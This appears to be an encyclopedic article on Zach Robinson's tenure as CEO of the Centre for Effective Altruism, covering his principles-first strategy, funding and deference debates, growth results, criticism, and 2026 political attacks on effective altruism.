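Robinson started as CEA's chief executive in mid-February 2024, while still an Anthropic trustee. A three-person search committee, which included CEA's former head Max Dalton, had considered hundreds of potential candidates. According to *Zach Robinson will be CEA’s next CEO*, the committee used dozens of blinded work tests, in which the markers did not know the candidates' identities. Dalton said it also discussed strategy with Robinson, reviewed his work history and called his references. Both Effective Ventures boards supported the choice unanimously.

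CEA had 34 staff, and its direction was unsettled. The board and the search committee had been open to candidates who would change its strategy. One commenter on the announcement believed that several CEA teams wanted to become independent, many staff now worried most about AI, and there was little money to build up the rest of EA. Another warned of a growing backlash, partly from investors angry about the attempt to remove Sam Altman at OpenAI, and partly from people inside EA who thought its institutions were too close to AI companies.

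Besides its conferences, local groups and Forum, CEA runs online introductory courses and a newsletter. It also has a communications team and a community health team, which tries to prevent and deal with interpersonal problems in the movement.

### Principles before causes

Robinson set out his direction in August 2024, in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*. EA, he wrote, is bigger than AI safety, effective giving or any other single cause. Its value lies in asking how best to help others, and in the tools it offers for working out an answer. CEA would promote four principles:

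- Impartiality means helping those who need it most, even if they are far away or unlike us.
- Scope sensitivity means caring more about a problem the more people or animals it affects.
- Scout mindset means trying to find out what is true instead of defending what you already believe.
- Recognition of tradeoffs means accepting that time and money spent on one problem can't go to another.

His main argument was that people change their minds when they meet others who share their values but have reached different conclusions. In a 2019 survey of the movement, 42 per cent of respondents said they had prioritised a different cause when they first joined. A campaign that recruits people directly to fight malaria gives them less reason to reconsider. People working on different causes can also learn from one another. AI safety advocates had asked animal welfare advocates for advice on regulation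 and on getting companies to adopt safety measures voluntarily, and Robinson doubted that the two groups would have worked together without EA.

The survey shows that people in EA often switch causes, but it doesn't show whether they have good reasons. The figure would be similar in a community that nudged newcomers towards its leaders' favourite cause.

Robinson accepted that there was a case for putting more resources into specific causes, or for letting EA split up. He agreed with critics about some of the community's problems, including its lack of diversity, echo chambers and conflicts of interest. But he wanted to fix these problems rather than abandon the community, and he knew of no comparable community without flaws. He did not claim that his approach was much better than building up a single field. He wanted some organisations to take each approach, and CEA to focus on principles.

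### How he came to take AI risk seriously

Robinson used his own history as an example. A friend had tried for years to interest him in AI safety without mentioning EA, but failed. The friend then told him Open Philanthropy was hiring. Robinson joined because he wanted a career devoted to helping others, and worked there on global health and farm animal welfare before engaging more with AI.

At first Robinson saw AI safety as "a delusion of privileged tech bros in the Bay Area". He thought they focused on theoretical risks that felt close to home and made their work seem important, while the global poor and caged animals suffered real harm. He changed his mind after many hours of conversation with people who ranked causes differently but shared his principles. It mattered to him that many of them were vegans who gave a tenth of their income to the poor, not just engineers hoping to get rich.

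His original objection was largely about motives, and meeting generous people who had nothing obvious to gain answers it well. This helps explain why he started listening, but it is weak evidence that advanced AI is dangerous. He did not say which arguments persuaded him.

By 2024 he took AI safety "very seriously". In a footnote to his August post, he said he was inclined to prioritise AI significantly more than other existential risks, which are those that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. He expected many people to disagree, and said he also cared about AI for reasons other than existential risk. He hoped CEA's work would help humanity navigate advanced AI, but this wasn't his only reason for promoting EA. He was still unsure how to compare causes. He did not estimate the chance of a catastrophe or say how fast companies should develop AI.

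His public position had changed little by November 2026, when the news agency AFP interviewed him for eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He said AI safety was getting more emphasis than any other cause, but that it "would be false to say EA is AI safety". He added that global health and development had for many years received much more money than AI.

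### Who decides what CEA emphasises

Robinson expected AI safety to keep getting the most attention at CEA, though he sometimes worried that this could go too far. The 2023 programme of EA Global, CEA's main conference series, shows the balance he inherited. A third of the content on the three main stages covered questions that cut across causes. Of the rest, 64 per cent concerned existential risk, 21 per cent global health and development, and 15 per cent animal welfare. Existential risk, which includes pandemics and nuclear war as well as AI, therefore took up about 43 per cent of all main-stage content. In 2024 CEA devoted its Bay Area conference to global catastrophic risks, but dropped the theme the following year.

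The imbalance was partly due to CEA's funding, most of which came from an Open Philanthropy team that focuses on risks from emerging technologies. Robinson thought it would probably be wrong to spend that team's money on a conference purely about animal welfare. To get more funding, CEA also had to do well on the measures its funders cared about.

Robinson had mixed feelings about CEA deferring to some extent to people who had thought hard about which causes matter most. He pointed to the Meta Coordination Forum, a gathering of people in key EA roles. CEA could cite a survey of attendees to justify more emphasis on existential risk, then invite more people who work on it, and the next survey would show even stronger support for that emphasis.

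Readers of the post thought the funders' influence went further. One argued that what CEA can get funded for affects who wants to work there, and therefore which experts the staff trust. Robinson had noted that the groups CEA might defer to largely agree with one another. If the reader is right, that agreement counts for less, because the groups aren't independent. The reader suggested publishing rules to protect community builders from being judged by the causes their recruits chose.

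Another comparison was with an imaginary "Center for Medical Studies" that gets 80 per cent of its money from people interested only in cardiology. It could reasonably hire cardiologists and hold a cardiology conference, but it should not use a name that suggests a balanced view of medicine. Robinson had been open about the funding, which answers any charge of concealment but doesn't make CEA less dependent on it.

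Robinson rejected the alternative of having CEA follow the priorities of the community as a whole. He argued that some members have thought much harder than others about which causes matter, and that CEA does not exist solely to serve EA's members. "I view the community as CEA’s team, not its customers," he wrote. He later told a reader that CEA should treat the community's views, weighted by how much thought people had given the question, as one consideration among many.

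This was the most disputed line in the post. One commenter thought it sounded like a way to avoid answering criticism from the community. Another pointed out that four of CEA's five programmes work by providing services to members, often free or at a discount. This commenter accepted that CEA does so to improve the world, but compared it to a business, which serves people to make a profit but still has customers.

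A former CEA employee replied that the organisation is called the Centre for Effective Altruism, not the Centre for Effective Altruists. A commenter from Lightcone, which runs the discussion site LessWrong, answered that much of CEA's power comes from people seeing it as the community's representative, and that this power carries obligations.

The participants then disagreed about which of CEA's activities depend on the community's consent. One argued that CEA should be free to run its conferences as it likes because anyone can organise a rival one, but that it makes sense to have only one main Forum and one community health team. The Lightcone commenter, who had helped found EA Global, replied that CEA took over an earlier EA conference because both sides wanted a single central one. This history weakens the case for letting CEA run its conferences as it likes, and the other participant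 partly conceded the point.

### Stewardship, and the refusal to become an AI organisation

In March 2025 Robinson and Oscar Howie, his chief of staff, published a strategy for the next two years. CEA would remain a single organisation, keep its principles-first approach "rather than becoming an AI org", and take more responsibility for the health and direction of EA as a whole, which they called stewardship. Just before Robinson arrived, CEA's approach had been mainly to provide infrastructure and support.

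They stressed that stewardship did not mean ownership. CEA did not want to be EA's only leader and welcomed competitors, but it would accept friction with people in the community if it thought the greater good required it. This developed the idea behind "team, not customers", but the community still has no formal way to overrule its steward.

Robinson spent 2024 preparing, and CEA deliberately did not try to expand the movement that year. It cut its spending by $5.9 million, or 24 per cent, while making more than 20 hires. Robinson visited over half a dozen countries and held more than 200 one-to-one meetings. CEA then put growth at the centre of its strategy, together with a better public image for EA, a wider range of donors and a stronger CEA. Robinson and Howie thought the movement had spent more than two years on the defensive after FTX collapsed, and that visible growth would show funders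 and possible recruits that it had recovered.

At about the same time, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours decided to concentrate on AI. CEA responded that its own approach would not change. It agreed that reducing AI risk was critically important and saw the decision as a legitimate application of EA principles, though it might disagree with some details. It also regretted that 80,000 Hours would do less for EA in general.

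Robinson wanted someone to keep providing career advice that did not favour one cause. CEA itself still covered a range of causes, but he did not think it should take on this work yet, because it lacked the staff and had other priorities. He hoped that Probably Good, another careers organisation, would fill much of the gap, and thought that a board listing EA opportunities, which CEA had recently taken over, could also help.

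CEA reported that the number of people engaging with its programmes grew by 20 to 25 per cent at each level of involvement in 2025, against a target of 7.5 to 10 per cent. Its spending rose by 0.4 per cent, excluding activities it had absorbed from elsewhere. It held its largest EA Global to date and increased the number of its smaller EA Summits from three to nine. It also merged with EA Funds, a group of grantmaking funds. The group's Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined.

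Other results were weaker. CEA wanted seven full-time communications staff by the end of the year but had three, after five hires and three departures. Robinson and Howie thought it unlikely that their work since the spring had measurably changed public opinion of EA. For 2026 they aimed for growth of 10 to 15 per cent, less than CEA had achieved in 2025, to leave time to prepare for faster growth from 2027.

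CEA produced these figures itself, and they measure participation, not how much good the participants went on to do. Robinson and Howie's best guess was that CEA had become substantially more cost-effective, but they said it needed better ways to measure this. CEA's fundraising plans did little to reduce its reliance on one funder, because the new fundraisers it hoped to hire in 2026 were mainly meant to raise money for EA Funds to give away, not for CEA's running costs.

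### The case against growth

The most detailed criticism of the strategy came in May 2026, in hbesceli's (2026) *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA*. hbesceli had worked on CEA's groups team from 2016 to 2021, and at one of the EA Funds from 2025 until March 2026. hbesceli supported principles-first stewardship but thought CEA was not practising it, because CEA was asking how to make EA bigger instead of first asking whether EA really lives by its principles.

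hbesceli argues that recruitment conflicts with open inquiry. If CEA measures success by how many people move into certain jobs, it has already decided what the answer to "How can I do the most good?" should look like. From 2018 to 2021 hbesceli ran a CEA programme that funded local organisers, and judged them mainly by case studies of members who had gone on to potentially high-impact jobs. The organisers often gave those members career advice, so they had a financial reason to steer people towards jobs that CEA would recognise as impressive. hbesceli now considers that method of evaluation a mistake.

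hbesceli also objected to CEA's treatment of the FTX collapse as damage to EA's brand. EA leaders had supported and celebrated Sam Bankman-Fried, so people had some reason to trust the movement less. On this view, the remedy is to become more trustworthy, and a plan for "honest and positive" messaging is a poor fit when the truth is unflattering.

The head of CEA's growth work defended the strategy in the comments on the post. They wrote that a question helps no one unless someone acts on it, and that CEA needs some measure of whether people are acting. They accepted that every measure has drawbacks and asked for evidence of where CEA was harming the community. Other readers thought it was fine to teach newcomers the answers EA has reached, as a science teacher does, while encouraging them to question those answers. One sceptic replied that the arguments about catastrophic AI risk are far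 less well established than cell biology, or even economics.

hbesceli's broader claim, that EA is dying as an intellectual project, relies mostly on personal impressions and an old Twitter poll. A reader brought survey data from 2024, which showed stable satisfaction overall but lower satisfaction among people who had joined earlier. Those figures come from too early to test Robinson's strategy. The account of the grants programme is stronger evidence, because it describes a specific incentive from the inside. But it predates Robinson, and hbesceli did not know how common the practice still was. CEA's current focus on the later stages of engagement, which it thinks best reflect real impact, could recreate the problem if local organisers' funding depended on it.

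### Trust and politics in 2026

In 2026 Robinson publicly apologised for how he and CEA had handled a sexual harassment matter. CEA had received a document containing inappropriate material about a colleague in late 2024, but did not investigate until she raised concerns in August 2025. He said CEA should have acted without her having to push for it, and promised staff training and a change in culture.

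He also criticised Manifund, a charitable funding platform, for hiring Caroline Ellison. She had run FTX's sister trading firm and gone to prison for her part in the fraud. Robinson said he believed in second chances, but that Ellison had not yet earned back the trust needed for a role with influence over finance and philanthropy. A recent conviction for financial fraud would rule someone out of a finance job at CEA. He acknowledged that nobody runs EA and that Manifund could hire anyone it liked, but said that for the foreseeable future CEA would stop giving it a platform, such as recruiting booths at conferences.

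CEA can't overrule another organisation, but the episode shows that it can exercise stewardship by controlling access to the movement's main events. Robinson's reasoning was also close to hbesceli's, since he treated FTX as a failure of trust that EA still had to learn from.

In September 2026 the Trump administration began attacking EA by name, after leading figures in AI called for slower development because of the risk of catastrophe. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", as Scribner (2026) reported in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said EA-linked groups were part of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that wanted tougher regulation. The administration argued that EA's view of AI safety could make the United States fall behind China, and Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Gold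 (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the administration's online pro-AI campaign also cast effective altruists as the enemy.

The attacks may not have worked. Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that hostility to AI seemed to have grown since the campaign began, citing a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity.

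Williams (2026) made the opposite complaint in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, arguing that EA was too closely tied to AI companies and too willing to let AI inherit the future.

Robinson told AFP that EA's ideas were "just strange enough that people genuinely misinterpret them sometimes", and that CEA could explain them better. He saw the scrutiny since the summer as an opportunity, because people were now curious about EA. Better explanations might help correct caricatures, such as the charge in a White House memo quoted by eNCA that EA prefers to save "shrimp over families". They are less likely to persuade officials who understand the warnings about AI and reject them, or critics like Williams, who objects to EA's ties with the industry.
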